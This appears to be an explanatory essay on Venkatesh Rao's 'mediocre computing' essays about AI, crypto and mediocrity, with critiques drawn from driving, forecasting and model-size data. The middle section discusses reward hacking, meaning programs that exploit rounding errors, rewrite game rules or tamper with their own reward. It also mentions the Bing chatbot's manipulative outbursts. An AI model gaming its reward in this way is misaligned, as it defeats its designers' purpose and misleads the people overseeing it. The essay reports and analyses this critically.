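# Venkatesh Rao's "Mediocre Computing": AI as mediocre rather than godlike

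## Who is Venkatesh Rao, and what did he mean by "mediocre"?

The essayist Venkatesh Rao uses the term "mediocre computing" for computer systems that work well enough to survive indefinitely in messy human settings such as language, money or roads (*The Mediocre Computing Trilemma*, 2023). He argues that AI in these settings should be judged against an ordinary person, and that matching one is harder than beating a chess champion. He also thinks talk of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, is confused.

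Rao published the first essay in the series, "The Dawn of Mediocre Computing", on 3 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write, answer and act through text. On the series home page, *Mediocre Computing*, Rao promises a single theory of not only AI but also crypto, robotics and the metaverse, and lists several of his older essays on mediocrity as forerunners. In those essays, "mediocre" is a technical term and close to a compliment.

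### The blog and its scene

In *Interview with Venkatesh Rao*, Therrien introduces Rao as a blogger and management consultant who has doctoral training in engineering and is sought out by technology executives as a coach. Rao worked briefly with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in 2014 and 2015. His main outlet was the blog Ribbonfarm, which ran from July 2007 to November 2024 and had 1,133 posts. Its best-known posts include "The Gervais Principle" (2009), a theory of office life, and "The Premium Mediocre Life of Maya Millennial" (2017). He closed the blog on his fiftieth birthday, saying in a farewell post on Ribbonfarm (2024) that the age of blogging had ended.

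Rao started his newsletter in 2015 as Breaking Smart, renamed it Ribbonfarm Studio in 2019, and has called it Contraptions since October 2024. He began the mediocre computing essays during the Ribbonfarm Studio years. Since 5 September 2026 he has used AI at every stage of writing the newsletter and no longer labels which posts involved it, because he says he was always "at least as sloppy" as the machines are now. By his own account, he builds grand theories on "questionable assumptions, flimsy evidence", which he excuses because the theories often enough give readers something to think about. His arguments about AI are of this kind and are best read as proposals.

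In *Ribbonfarm Resurrected*, Rao counts sixty contributors to Ribbonfarm, himself included, and credits himself with nearly four posts in five. Readers began meeting in person in 2011, and those meetings led to an annual gathering with short talks and open discussion. Ribbonfarm's *Refactor Camp* lists seven editions between 2012 and 2019, the first at the San Francisco Zoo and the last with about 120 people. The theme in 2018 was the economics of blockchains, and Rao later filed a talk from that year, "Bloodcoin", under mediocre computing.

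Many of these readers were also post-rationalists. The name comes from the rationalists, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the website LessWrong and tries to reason better by following a method. Perry, a contributing editor of Ribbonfarm, described the rationalists from outside as having "an almost fanatical devotion to Bayes' rule", the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. *Rational Magic*, published in The New Atlantis, describes the post-rationalists as a loose online subculture of writers, thinkers and internet trolls. They also go by TPOT, for "this part of Twitter".

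Gordon Seidoh Worley, one of the founders, describes in *Postrationality* how the two groups met. He traces his own circle to a house party in Berkeley around 2014 or 2015. He and his friends had watched people take rationality courses and still fail to get what they wanted from life, and they suspected that these people lacked practice in living by what they had reasoned out. They read Ribbonfarm alongside books on improvised theatre and adult development. Through the blog they found a wider group of people who had reached similar ideas without ever having been rationalists in the LessWrong sense.

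Perry mattered more to this scene than Rao did. *A Postrationalist Syllabus*, a half-joking canon by the insider eigenrobot, ranks her as the most important post-rationalist writer. Rao agrees that Ribbonfarm "somewhat awkwardly" became part of TPOT's founding legend, mainly through her. He describes himself as a distant uncle to a group a generation younger and politically far from him.

### Middling as a side effect

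Rao worked out what he meant by "mediocre" in Ribbonfarm's *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre* (2018). The essay began when Nate Eliot pitched him an article on humans as "premium mediocre" robots, borrowing Rao's own phrase for ordinary things with a superficial touch of luxury. The idea bothered Rao because people seemed to him mediocre in general, regardless of any function they might serve. He then remembered that Alan Turing once said in a cafeteria that he had no interest in a powerful brain and wanted "just a mediocre brain", something like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. Rao treats the joke as the earliest form of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell it from a person. But he thinks Turing used "mediocre" as nearly everyone does, to mean the middle of a scale from poor to excellent, and he considers that meaning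 wrong.

Rao's alternative depends on a distinction from James Carse's book *Finite and Infinite Games*. People play a finite game, such as a chess match, to win it, and an infinite game to keep playing. Rao's standard example of an infinite game is evolution, which has no last round and whose conditions change without notice. It is always too early to optimise in an infinite game, because a player who becomes the best under today's rules has used up reserves they may need when the rules change. Rao uses "mediocrity" to mean resistance to optimising for the current game. This resistance usually produces middling scores as a by-product.

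His main example is the dinosaurs. The most impressive of them were large predators, superb at being dinosaurs, and they died out after the asteroid struck. The survivors were unimpressive gliding and flying ones, whose descendants are the birds. Rao's point is that flight of a poor sort was already there, somewhat useful and nobody's main asset, before it became decisive. No foresight came into it. (The palaeontology is loose: birds had been flying for tens of millions of years by the time of the impact, so theirs was hardly a game that did not yet exist.)

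A reader who signed as Jay objected in the comments on the Ribbonfarm essay that natural selection favours specialists in a stable environment, where the waste that comes with mediocrity hurts more than the adaptability helps. Mediocrity is therefore a bet that the environment will change. Jay thought it was still a good bet in the Silicon Valley of 2018, though a worse one than twenty years earlier. Another commenter, Blissex, added that specialists may wipe out the generalists long before the environment changes in the generalists' favour.

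Rao can accept most of this. His definition already limits mediocrity to conditions where optimising is always premature, and his early fliers got some use out of their wings in the meantime. But he cannot keep the essay's boldest claim, that mediocrity is the "sine qua non of survival itself". Given Jay's objection, that claim depends on how often the rules change and how fierce the competition is between changes, and Rao estimates neither.

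### Getting away with it

Rao distinguishes mediocrity from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for stopping at the first adequate answer. Someone who satisfices accepts a list of requirements and meets them with as little effort as possible, and so is still playing a finite game. A mediocre player is indifferent to the list. He does whatever comes easily, breaks some requirements without noticing, and changes his behavior only when somebody objects, which is how he learns which requirements are enforced.

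Rao, a strict vegetarian, uses restaurants to illustrate the difference between good and mediocre. A good restaurant meets his requirements in good faith, while a mediocre one leaves the meat out of his sandwich because he would see it and complain, but may well serve him soup made with chicken stock because he probably won't taste it. He connects this with the Hindi phrase *chalta hai*, roughly "it will do", a way of judging a situation without reference to any standard.

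The restaurant example is vivid, but it introduces a second idea. The dinosaurs had something in reserve, while the restaurant has learned what it can get away with. Nothing in the story suggests that cheating on the stock better prepares it for a change in the restaurant trade. Rao uses "mediocre" for both ideas, which weakens his treatment of computers.

He also separates soft from hard mediocrity. Soft mediocrity means falling short in an activity where excellence and error-free work are possible, as a middling chess player or a careless assembly-line worker does. Hard mediocrity occurs in activities so open-ended and messy that nobody has a settled idea of excellent or even correct performance. Rao's examples are the account executives, television producers and telephone sanitisers in Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The other people on their planet send them away as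 useless, then die of a disease caught from dirty telephones. People can make a great deal of money in such jobs, but Rao thinks the jobs can only be done in a mediocre way.

The doubled word in the title comes from a game. Rao half remembers it from Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas*. The middle score wins each round, and after several rounds the match goes to the player with the middle number of round wins. These are the scores he gives, with the winner of each round under that rule:

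| Round | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Bob |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | Alice |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Alice |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Charlie |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Alice |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | Charlie |

Alice wins three rounds, Charlie two and Bob one, so Charlie wins the match with the middle score. Rao's published tally mistakenly gives round 3 to Bob and round 5 to Charlie. That makes three rounds for Charlie, two for Bob and one for Alice, so he declares Bob the winner. The lesson is the same under either tally. The player who hits the middle most often loses the match for that reason. Being the best at mediocrity would be a kind of excellence, so a mediocre player has to be mediocre at that too. The game is an imperfect model because a clever player could train for it, and because its fixed rules and winner make it finite in Carse's sense.

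### What computers find hard

Rao wrote this to make a point about machines. He starts from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that abilities people find difficult, such as logic and chess, turned out to be easy for computers, while opening a door or walking down a street turned out to be hard. By 2018 Rao thought the second half of the paradox was starting to break down, because deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data, had begun to handle such problems. He concluded that they had only ever been "heavy", meaning that they needed more computing power.

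That left two kinds of problem that computers handle well. In one, people can write down the rules and define an error exactly, as in routine automation. In the other, there are too many possibilities for any formula, but the setting is still closed, as in the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go partly from human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. Rao observes that humans are mediocre at both kinds of problem. Their advantage is that they don't commit fully to whatever game is being scored, so they can leave it for new ones. He calls this Moravec's Wedge: "What is hard for computers is being mediocre." If he is right, the modest brain that Turing wanted is the hardest kind to build.

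Rao argues by elimination in his 2018 essay. He gives no measure of mediocrity, so readers can't tell from the essay when a computer has achieved it. He also has to deal with evidence that computers had already done so.

Rao drew his evidence from the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem", apparently named after the idler in the film *The Big Lebowski*. The "theorem", a quip without a proof, holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than tampering with its own reward function, the formula that scores a program's behaviour during training. Rao thought this a perfect definition of mediocrity for computers. He pointed to real cases that the writer Janelle Shane had collected. Some programs exploited tiny rounding errors in a simulated world to get free energy. Others rewrote the rules of the game from the inside, or obeyed the rules in ways that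 defeated their purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a standard difficulty in alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend. To Rao it looked like slacking off at work, but he kept the Wedge by adding that computers could so far do it only in closed test settings and could not yet compete at it in the open world.

Peter Le Bek, another commenter on the Ribbonfarm essay, saw a contradiction, because a computer that discovers an unenforced rule will exploit it far more persistently than a mediocre human would. A program that has tuned itself to a rounding error will also adapt badly once somebody fixes the bug.

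Le Bek seems to be right, at least by the definition Rao gives first. A program that gets its points by exploiting a rounding error relies on that one source and has nothing in reserve. Its designers see shirking because the task they had in mind goes undone, but the program is excellent at the game the formula actually scores. Reward hacking fits only Rao's second idea, the restaurant's habit of doing what it can get away with, and fits it poorly, since the program pursues points relentlessly, unlike the lazy restaurant. Bach's imagined AI comes a little closer if it fixes its reward once and then idles, but it doesn't prepare for anything either.

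Rao could drop the example without much weakening his argument. If reward hacking is optimisation, then the computers of 2018 were not mediocre even in their test settings, and the Wedge no longer needs its awkward exception. A third commenter, Senthil Gandhi, went further and suspected an impossibility result, under which any goal a human can write down for a machine will produce a tool and never a creature with human slack. Neither he nor Rao offered a proof.

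### Mediocratopia

Rao turned the theme into a series the following year. In Ribbonfarm's *Mediocratopia* (2019), he defined mediocrity as "optimization resistance and withheld reserves" and imagined a long-lived world made of good-enough parts, especially the human ones. A reader, Stefano Zorzi, worried that only the well-off could afford mediocrity in a society hostile to it. The series had reached its eighth part by September 2019, according to *Myth, Culture, Form*, and a book is due.

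The politics behind it are clearest in *Design for Mediocrity*, a Twitter thread from the same winter (Rao, 2019). Rao argued that a society which wages war on the ordinary will end up with exceptional people at the top, robots in the middle and broken people at the bottom. He wrote that progress comes from replacing the genius a job once needed "not with an AI", but with something that "a half-engaged slacker can phone in". In January 2019 he was still contrasting AI with mediocrity, but within four years he had come to see AI as mediocre.

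## What is mediocre computing, and is it harder than excellence?

ChatGPT changed Rao's mind. In *The Dawn of Mediocre Computing* (2022), he wrote that computers, which already overwhelmed the best humans at chess and Go, had now "done something far harder: achieved parity with David Brooks at writing". Rao treats Brooks, then an opinion columnist at The New York Times, as the model of a mediocre writer, and places himself at the same level.

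Nobody knows how to run an objective contest for the best writing. The nearest thing is the Nobel Prize in Literature, where a committee makes a subjective choice. Rao concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether an AI writes better than the best humans, and that the right test is whether readers can tell the AI's writing from a mediocre human's.

Rao didn't run that test, but he appended four answers in which ChatGPT compared machine learning with blockchains, which are records shared across many computers without a central authority. He labelled the answers as ChatGPT's, called them "almost the text equivalent of stock photography", and said they were close to what he would have written as a first attempt. He also warned that they contained a couple of glaring mistakes, which he left readers to find. One is probably the claim that both technologies are decentralised by design, since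 in the next answer ChatGPT describes machine learning models as typically centralised. Rao was only one reader, and he knew ChatGPT had written the answers, so his verdict shows that they were useful to him but not that they were indistinguishable from a person's.

Rao defines mediocre computing as the attempt to match mediocre humans in "realish" domains, where excellence is ill-posed, meaning that it has no definite answer. Excellent computing is the attempt to surpass the best humans in closed, artificial domains, where excellence is well-posed. He considers mediocre computing both harder and far more useful.

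By December 2022 Rao thought that computers could compete at mediocrity in the open world, which he had denied in 2018. But he was now also using a different test, middling scores, which he had earlier treated as a by-product of keeping reserves. A chatbot can write like Brooks and have nothing in reserve, so ChatGPT's arrival doesn't affect Rao's older claim about reserves.

### Realish domains

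Rao uses "realish" for settings that human design has partly insulated from nature, such as cities, workplaces, shops and roads. His definition has six parts.

| Part of the definition | What Rao means | His illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Open enough | The boundaries leak, and unexpected things get in | A child can run into the road, but no new piece can enter a chessboard |
| Structured enough | Laws exist, but they don't cover everything and enforcement is imperfect | Grammar is weaker than physics and settles less than the rules of chess |
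| Gamified enough | Standards, rewards and competition exist, but they are not the whole of it | None |
| Resourced enough | The setting supplies some of what survival takes, cheaply or for free | Charging outlets and maintenance shops for a self-driving car |
| Artificial but illegible criteria | People pursue a success that nobody can define crisply | "Getting rich", or a column in The New York Times |
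| Survival at better odds than in the wild | Middling performance is enough to stay in the game | A newsletter writer can live twice as long as a prehistoric ancestor |

Chess and Go are stylised wars with exact rules and a numerical ranking of players. Real generals have no such ranking, and their biographers argue over whether they were geniuses or lucky. In 2022, Rao thought computing was just starting to reach mediocrity in war, with drones that people pilot much as they would play a video game.

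Rao's robotaxi example shows how much survival depends on the setting. A self-driving car in the wilderness could not build a charging station or repair itself, just as most modern humans could not find food and water there. On maintained roads, with signs and somewhat reliable rules, the car could probably "survive" by earning enough in fares to pay for its own power and upkeep.

Part of the thesis is true by definition if a realish domain is one where middling performance is enough to survive. The open question is whether writing, money and driving are such domains, and whether they will stay so once machines supply mediocre work almost for free. Rao offers a discouraging comparison when he says ChatGPT did to the school essay what cameras did to photorealistic painting. But he also predicts, half in jest, a far future in which Brooks-like humans and Brooks-equivalent computers live in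 "an awkward symbiosis".

Rao has since encountered the problem himself. In 2026 he put a chatbot trained on his old blog online, and readers ran more than 1,500 sessions in a couple of weeks at a cost of just over $150, or about ten cents each. He had expected them to explore the archive, but he reports in *Many Act 2 Games are Afoot* that they most often used the chatbot as a much cheaper substitute for hiring him as a consultant.

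### Harder than chess?

Starting from Moravec's paradox, Rao places mediocre computing in "a whole higher category of hardness". A chess player has to be exceptional to make even an ordinary living from prize money. Someone in a realish domain can get by on ordinary performance, but has to handle problems Rao calls "human-complete", such as earning a living, which seem to draw on everything a person can do. The programmer of a chess machine also knows every kind of move it will face, while nobody can list everything a machine might encounter on a street.

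The order of events supports Rao's view that mediocrity is harder for computers than excellence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, about 25 years before a chatbot could write a passable essay on almost any subject.

Rao compares the best performance in a closed domain with middling performance in an open one, which changes both the level of performance and the kind of domain. Within any single domain, matching the best people is at least as hard as matching average ones, so the open task is harder because it is open, not because the performance is mediocre. Rao's slogan that mediocre is harder than excellent therefore amounts to the claim that open domains are harder than closed ones. That claim is plausible and worth making, but less surprising than the slogan. He gives no measure that would show a difference of category rather than degree.

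### Language and money

Rao's ambitions for mediocre computing involve crypto as much as AI, and the essay's subtitle credits both with "mediocre-human parity". He calls language and money the two great realish domains because vast numbers of mediocre people earn good livings by producing words or moving money around. He argues that large language models are the right way for software to take over language, and that blockchains are the right way for it to take over money. Brooks's counterpart in the money domain is the average central banker.

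Rao gives much less evidence for that second parity claim, about money. He could show ChatGPT's answers to support the claim about writing, but he names no case of a blockchain doing a central banker's job.

Rao also calls AI and crypto "mathematical evil twins of sorts", each incomplete without the other, and compares unifying them to unifying relativity and quantum mechanics. He gives two hints of a deeper connection. The first is that AI can produce fake images and recordings, while cryptography can authenticate real ones. The second is that crypto attracts hackers, and machine learning can search its code for weaknesses. Rao says he is after something deeper than products that combine the two, but his examples only show what one technology can do for or against the other, which doesn't suggest that they share any underlying mathematics. He admits that he is "not even mediocre at computer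 science stuff" and hopes to annoy better minds into finding the right answers.

At least one early reader, the blogger Bownds (2022), kept the crypto half. In *The dawn of mediocre computing*, he posted excerpts that his son had chosen, including the passage on language and money, and complained that the original was far too long. Rao expected a worse reception. In *State of the Studio 2022*, Rao (2022) called the series "probably the most contrarian uphill battle I'm fighting". Many people doubted that AI and crypto would converge, and the two camps were in a culture war. The timing was also bad, because crypto was at the bottom of its cycle and AI was at a peak. He asked readers to judge the idea over ten years.

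### Infinity, secrets and courage

Rao tried in three follow-up essays to say what the technologies have in common. Only paying subscribers can read past the openings.

In *Computing as an Infinite Game* (December 2022), Rao added robotics and the metaverse to the theory and proposed that all four technologies face some kind of infinity. A blockchain builds a history with no planned end. Deep learning accumulates memory from inputs that nobody has limited in advance. Robots and virtual worlds operate in surroundings that can change in arbitrary ways while the computer acts. Rao argues that a system in such conditions does best to keep the game going, and that mediocrity is the rational response. This returns to the older meaning of "mediocrity", which was set aside in the comparison with Brooks. Infinity is a rather loose basis for grouping these technologies, however, because an email server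 also runs with no planned end and receives messages that nobody could list beforehand.

In the more precise trilemma of February 2023, a system can have only two of three properties: forgivability, unguessability and permissionlessness. Rao bases this on how crypto and AI treat secret information. In crypto, people must assume that any data they haven't locked with a cryptographic key is public, and privacy that depends on good manners doesn't count. AI companies learn from whatever is public without asking, and expect the value they create to earn them forgiveness. This leads to political fights over government back doors into encryption in crypto, and over scraping in AI. Rao thinks the outcome will leave either individuals strong and groups weak, or the reverse.

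The natural reading of the triangle is that AI gives up secrets and crypto gives up forgiveness, since nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction. An ordinary bank would then be the remaining case, because it protects secrets and can undo mistakes, but customers need its permission. The scheme fits these examples well, but in the public part of the essay Rao asserts the limit without deriving it, so a system with all three properties remains conceivable.

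Rao's *Courage in Computing* (2023) turns from what mediocre computing is to how engineers practise it. It begins with a story, possibly apocryphal, that the programming language Ada had no clear way to end a program because its designers meant it for missiles, and the program would end when the missile blew up. Rao treats courage here as a property of the design. The language C lets programmers handle memory directly, despite the dangers, because software close to the hardware can't include protection from every mistake. Contracts on the Ethereum blockchain are similarly dangerous because they move real money irreversibly.

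Rao contrasts this attitude with two that he calls wishful. In "aligned computing", people seek a world safer than it can be, and in "accelerationist computing", they seek one more exciting than it can be. Both put human wishes at the centre, while the goal of mediocre computing is "evolvability", the capacity of technology to keep producing better systems through trial and error. He guesses that nine-tenths of the software in successful use is mediocre in this sense, and that very little working code reflects either of the other two attitudes.

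That last claim was already doubtful in March 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, a method that alignment researchers helped to develop, so the product that prompted Rao's series was partly aligned computing. Rao also stretches "mediocre" again. He now praises engineers who over-engineer the boring parts so that the missile doesn't explode on the launch pad, which is a stricter standard than that of the 2018 restaurant with its chicken stock.

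### What became of the unification

Rao never delivered the single theory, but he returned to the idea in his 2023 essay *Magic, Mundanity and Deep Protocolization*, where he described AI as adding a touch of magic to familiar tools. Protocols, the shared rules that let separate systems work together, remove friction until people stop noticing them. His example is buying a digital collectible through one application and finding it already displayed in another, because both read the same blockchain. He was tempted to redefine mediocre computing as computing that is "at once magical and mundane". This definition describes how the technologies feel to use and has little to do with matching a mediocre human.

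By the end of that year, Rao was less confident. He conceded in *State of the Studio 2023* (Rao, 2023) that the series had "mostly got pwned by AI". Only one of its new essays was about a technology other than AI, and he thought grand unification might be "premature to attempt".

The project moved elsewhere under another name. In 2023 Rao ran Summer of Protocols, a research programme that paid 33 people to study protocols, with money from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. Rao's *In Search of Hardness* borrows the writer Josh Stark's idea that blockchains, like laws and money, supply "hardness", meaning fixed points that make the future more predictable. Rao also described the relationship between AI and crypto in a new way, "AI cuts, crypto chooses", after the fair way of sharing a cake, in which one child cuts and the other picks first. This suggests a balance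 of power between two separate parties, which is a more modest idea than a shared mathematical root.

A study group on the formal theory of protocols followed, and Rao (2025) reported on its reading in *Constructing the Evil Twin of AI*. The members discussed process calculi, which are mathematical languages for describing what can happen when independent systems interact, such as a coffee machine and a computer scientist. This is the closest the project has come to the technical work that Rao called for in 2022. In 2026 the programme became the Protocol Institute, with Rao as director of research. In *Inventing New Nature*, Rao calls AI and crypto "natural duals" but admits that the nature of the duality is "far from clear". He points instead to practical combinations, such as AI agents that pay each other in crypto and methods for proving that a model ran correctly without revealing the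 data. In 2022 he had set aside this kind of product-level convergence as beside the point.

Rao has a stake in both halves, which he discloses. The Ethereum Foundation has paid for nearly all of the protocol work, at about a million dollars a year, and he has advised the AI chip company Tenstorrent since 2019.

Rao traces what he calls New Nature, a world of technological laws almost as unbreakable as physical ones, to the discovery of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets and sign messages. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that this cryptography depends on shaky mathematical assumptions which AI might overturn. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now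 protecting the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected. AI and crypto are as entangled as Rao suspected, but if AI can weaken the cryptography that crypto depends on, the balance of power between them is less stable than his cake-cutting formula implies.

### Counting crashes and forecast errors

Rao himself chose the robotaxi as an example. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Rao lists roads as a realish domain, but excellence on this measure is well-posed because anyone can count injury crashes and fewer is better. The cars are far beyond parity with the ordinary driver, though they may not match the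 best drivers, since the comparison doesn't single those out.

Rao pairs open domains with ill-posed excellence and closed domains with well-posed excellence. Driving fits neither definition, because it is an open domain with at least one clear measure of success.

Forecasting is similar. The events come from the open world, but forecasters state probabilities and the organisers score them against what happened. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie in a separate comparison, in which a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. These professionals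 were well above the mediocre standard that Rao set.

So parity was not a ceiling in either field. Rao never quite said it would be, but he defined mediocre computing as computing that "aims for parity" and imagined a distant future full of Brooks-equivalents, both of which suggest that computing would stay at that level for a long time. AI has moved past parity even in his own writing. In 2022 he imagined touching up ChatGPT's text a little and passing it off as his own. Three years later, in *Revenge of the Dilettantes*, he called his essay "Configurancy" the first he could not have written in any version without AI, which had supplied knowledge, ideas and even the name of the central concept. This is weaker evidence than the crash figures, because a collaborator can add a great deal without being the better writer, but AI still contributed more than he expected of a mediocre machine.

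The rest of the Waymo story provides Rao's best reply. On 11 November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. It still paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, while its cars went on giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The cars were barred from freeways despite their superb crash record. They lacked an ability that most mediocre drivers use without thinking, which is to see a row of police cars and stop. A closure is also the kind of new element that can't appear in chess, where the set of pieces is fixed.

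On this view, crash rates and forecasting scores measure performance in closed games that people have cut out of open domains. Machines can excel at these games, as they have at proving theorems, but survival in the whole domain still depends on criteria that nobody has written down. In a forecasting contest, for example, somebody has already chosen the questions and set the rules for settling them. There is no similar score for judging which questions are worth asking.

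The reply saves the thesis, but if Rao can reclassify any task as a closed game once a machine excels at it, no result could count against him. To make the thesis testable, he would have to say beforehand which parts of driving or writing will resist measurement, but in 2022 he named only the domains.

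## If AI is not a mind, what does Rao say it is, and who has taken that up?

"Mediocre" describes how well AI performs. Rao has also described what AI is in several ways since 2021, calling it stored time, digested text, a camera and the nucleus of a cell. In every version, the interesting part is the data people have accumulated, and the machine that processes it matters much less.

### Stored time

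Rao (2021), in *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence*, proposed that AI would be better named "AT", for "Artificial Time". He wrote the essay a year and a half before ChatGPT and later added it to his mediocre computing series. He began with a lesson from a 2009 paper by Google researchers, that simple algorithms with a lot of data beat complex algorithms with less.

Rao argues that people can't follow that advice because they can't pool raw experience. Someone who reads his essay gets conclusions shaped by his limitations, but not the experience behind them. Self-driving cars don't have this problem, since a whole fleet can learn from the miles each car drives. Training a model takes enormous computers, but the finished model often needs so little computing power that it can run on a phone. So a person can use the results of centuries of experience without owning the computers that processed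 it. Rao calls this accumulated experience "superhistory".

His main example is Magnus Carlsen, who took the world chess title in 2013 from Viswanathan Anand, a man 21 years older. Carlsen had grown up with strong chess programs, so Rao calls him a "latent centaur", after the chess term for a human and a computer playing as a team. Rao puts Carlsen's real playing age at 200, a number he admits he made up.

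Rao also thinks that ordinary lives contain less experience than their length suggests. A town of 10,000 people lives through a million person-years in a century, but most of those lives are alike, and Rao guesses that they hold about 230 years of distinct experience. He guesses that all of human history holds perhaps tens of thousands of years.

The Carlsen example is weaker than it looks. Rao defines a player's inherited "AI age" by the experience latent in the training data, but the chess programs of the 2000s relied mainly on fast search and handwritten rules. With little training data, they had little age to pass on by Rao's measure, though they did give Carlsen a very strong opponent that never got tired.

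Years are also a problematic unit for measuring what someone learns, because the time a discovery took is a poor guide to how much it is worth to the person who learns it. A commenter on a later homage to Rao, *It's Not Superintelligence, It's Superhistory*, asked whether a student who learns germ theory, which humanity worked out only in the late 1800s, gains 35,000 years at once, and then just 200 more for learning about a type of immune cell.

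Rao predicted that somebody would turn hiring into a game that an AI could practise against itself, as DeepMind had done with Go, and would find surprising and excellent candidates that way. This prediction shows a limit of the idea, because hiring is an open domain in Rao's later terms, and no rule determines whether a company hired the right person.

### Persons made of text

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, unsettled early users with paranoid and manipulative outbursts. Rao, who had read the reports but not tried the chatbot, argued in *Text is All You Need* (2023) that people were alarmed because a computer was acting ordinary, with all the neuroses that implies, not because it was superhuman.

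He concluded that a large pile of text and some statistics are enough to produce personhood. By "personhood" he means whatever leads another person to sincerely treat something as a person and to feel treated as one in return. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished relating to a "you" from relating to an "it". Rao concedes that the definition is circular, but it works as long as everyone agrees on at least one person to start from. It excludes the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away*, because the castaway is pretending and could stop, whereas some of Sydney's users apparently could not stop treating the chatbot as a person.

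Rao compares this with acting. David Suchet made Hercule Poirot convincing by absorbing Agatha Christie's text and adding a few tricks, such as clenching a penny between his buttocks to get the walk right. A chatbot likewise starts from text that distils many real people and performs it live.

Rao found doubt missing. To doubt, he argues, is to notice that one's words may not fit the world, and a system that has only words has no world to compare them with. He therefore thinks the fullest kind of AI would need a body. One commenter replied that it should be fairly easy to build a chatbot that convinces users it is full of doubt. This is a good objection, because Rao accepts a convincing performance as enough for personhood but not for doubt, and he needs a reason for treating the two differently. Another reader thought Rao had skipped the real hurdle, consciousness, and had only described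 people getting too attached to an interface.

Rao deliberately set consciousness aside, so that second complaint doesn't refute him. But it does limit what he can claim, because his evidence is about how people respond to chatbots and reveals little about the chatbots themselves. He has since moved some way towards this reading. In *Writing Liveness*, Rao (2026) recalled arguing that text can sustain "plausible illusions of personhood", though he added that such illusions may be all there is.

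### A camera that looks like an engine

Ten months after the Sydney essay, Rao published *A Camera, Not an Engine* (2023), the version of his view that he still recommends to new readers of his newsletter. Its title reverses that of *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a book about financial economics by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. MacKenzie argued that economic theories seem only to describe markets, as a camera would, but actually change them, as an engine would. For instance, traders who priced options with a famous formula pushed real prices towards it. Rao thinks people make the opposite mistake about AI, taking it for an engine that generates text and pictures when it is really a camera that shows what was already in the data.

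Rao compares AI to the James Webb Space Telescope, with the training data as the sky and the chips and code as the telescope. The telescope collects infrared light rather than manufacturing its pictures of galaxies, and software adds false colours so that people can see the result.

Rao concludes that AI is a discovery rather than an invention. He groups it with computability, fractals and public-key cryptography, and counts steam engines and spreadsheets as inventions. He suggests that people prefer to think of frightening new things as inventions because they feel free to refuse an invention, whereas a discovery can't be undone. His main evidence is that AI's machinery seems far too simple to produce the results it does, much as the short formula z² + c generates the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endless detail.

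If the machinery is that simple, the intelligence must come from somewhere else. Rao thinks it is latent in the data and that training makes it explicit. Any large, coherent dataset should then yield its own sort of intelligence. He imagines a model trained on solar flares that people could ask where the sun will flare next.

The camera is the useful part of the essay. Rao also gave up "artificial time" there, saying it "now seems off", although he still thought it more accurate than comparisons with human or animal minds. He replaced it with a much vaguer suggestion, that AI has revealed a kind of memory belonging to all matter, and then wondered whether this formulation was only "a meaningless bit of mediocre poetry".

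### What does a parameter count measure?

In the camera essay, Rao makes one claim specific enough to check, that a model's number of parameters measures the dataset and not the model. Parameters are the adjustable values that training sets, and engineers describe a model by how many it has, as in "a 7B parameter model" for one with seven billion. Rao points out that nobody could sensibly train such a model on fifty words, and that seven billion parameters might be too few to hold a hundred internets.

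Meta's published figures for its Llama models count against him. The company trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in early 2023, and another of the same size on 2 trillion later that year. In 2024 it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 15 trillion. The size of a dataset therefore can't be worked out from the size of the model, since these models are nearly the same size but their datasets differ by a factor of about fifteen.

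Rao likens a 7B model to a six-foot tape measure, which can measure things within a certain range. "Six foot" describes the tape, not a table you measure with it. A parameter count likewise describes the model's capacity.

The same models give some support to his broader view that data matter more than clever machinery. The 2024 model was far more capable than its predecessors of about the same size. But Meta had also selected the data more carefully and changed its training methods, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the extra text.

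### When the camera starts to act

By 2026 AI systems were doing much more than answering questions. An AI agent works in a loop, in which it examines a situation, acts, compares the outcome with its prediction and acts again. In *A Camera, Not an Engine II*, Rao (2026) argues that an agent need not be an engine, even though this loop makes it sound like one.

Rao's answer depends on whether seeing or doing is ahead in the loop. In camera mode, seeing is ahead, and the agent gathers more information than it needs to steer its next action. In engine mode, doing is ahead, so the agent acts on little feedback and leaves side effects for other people to deal with.

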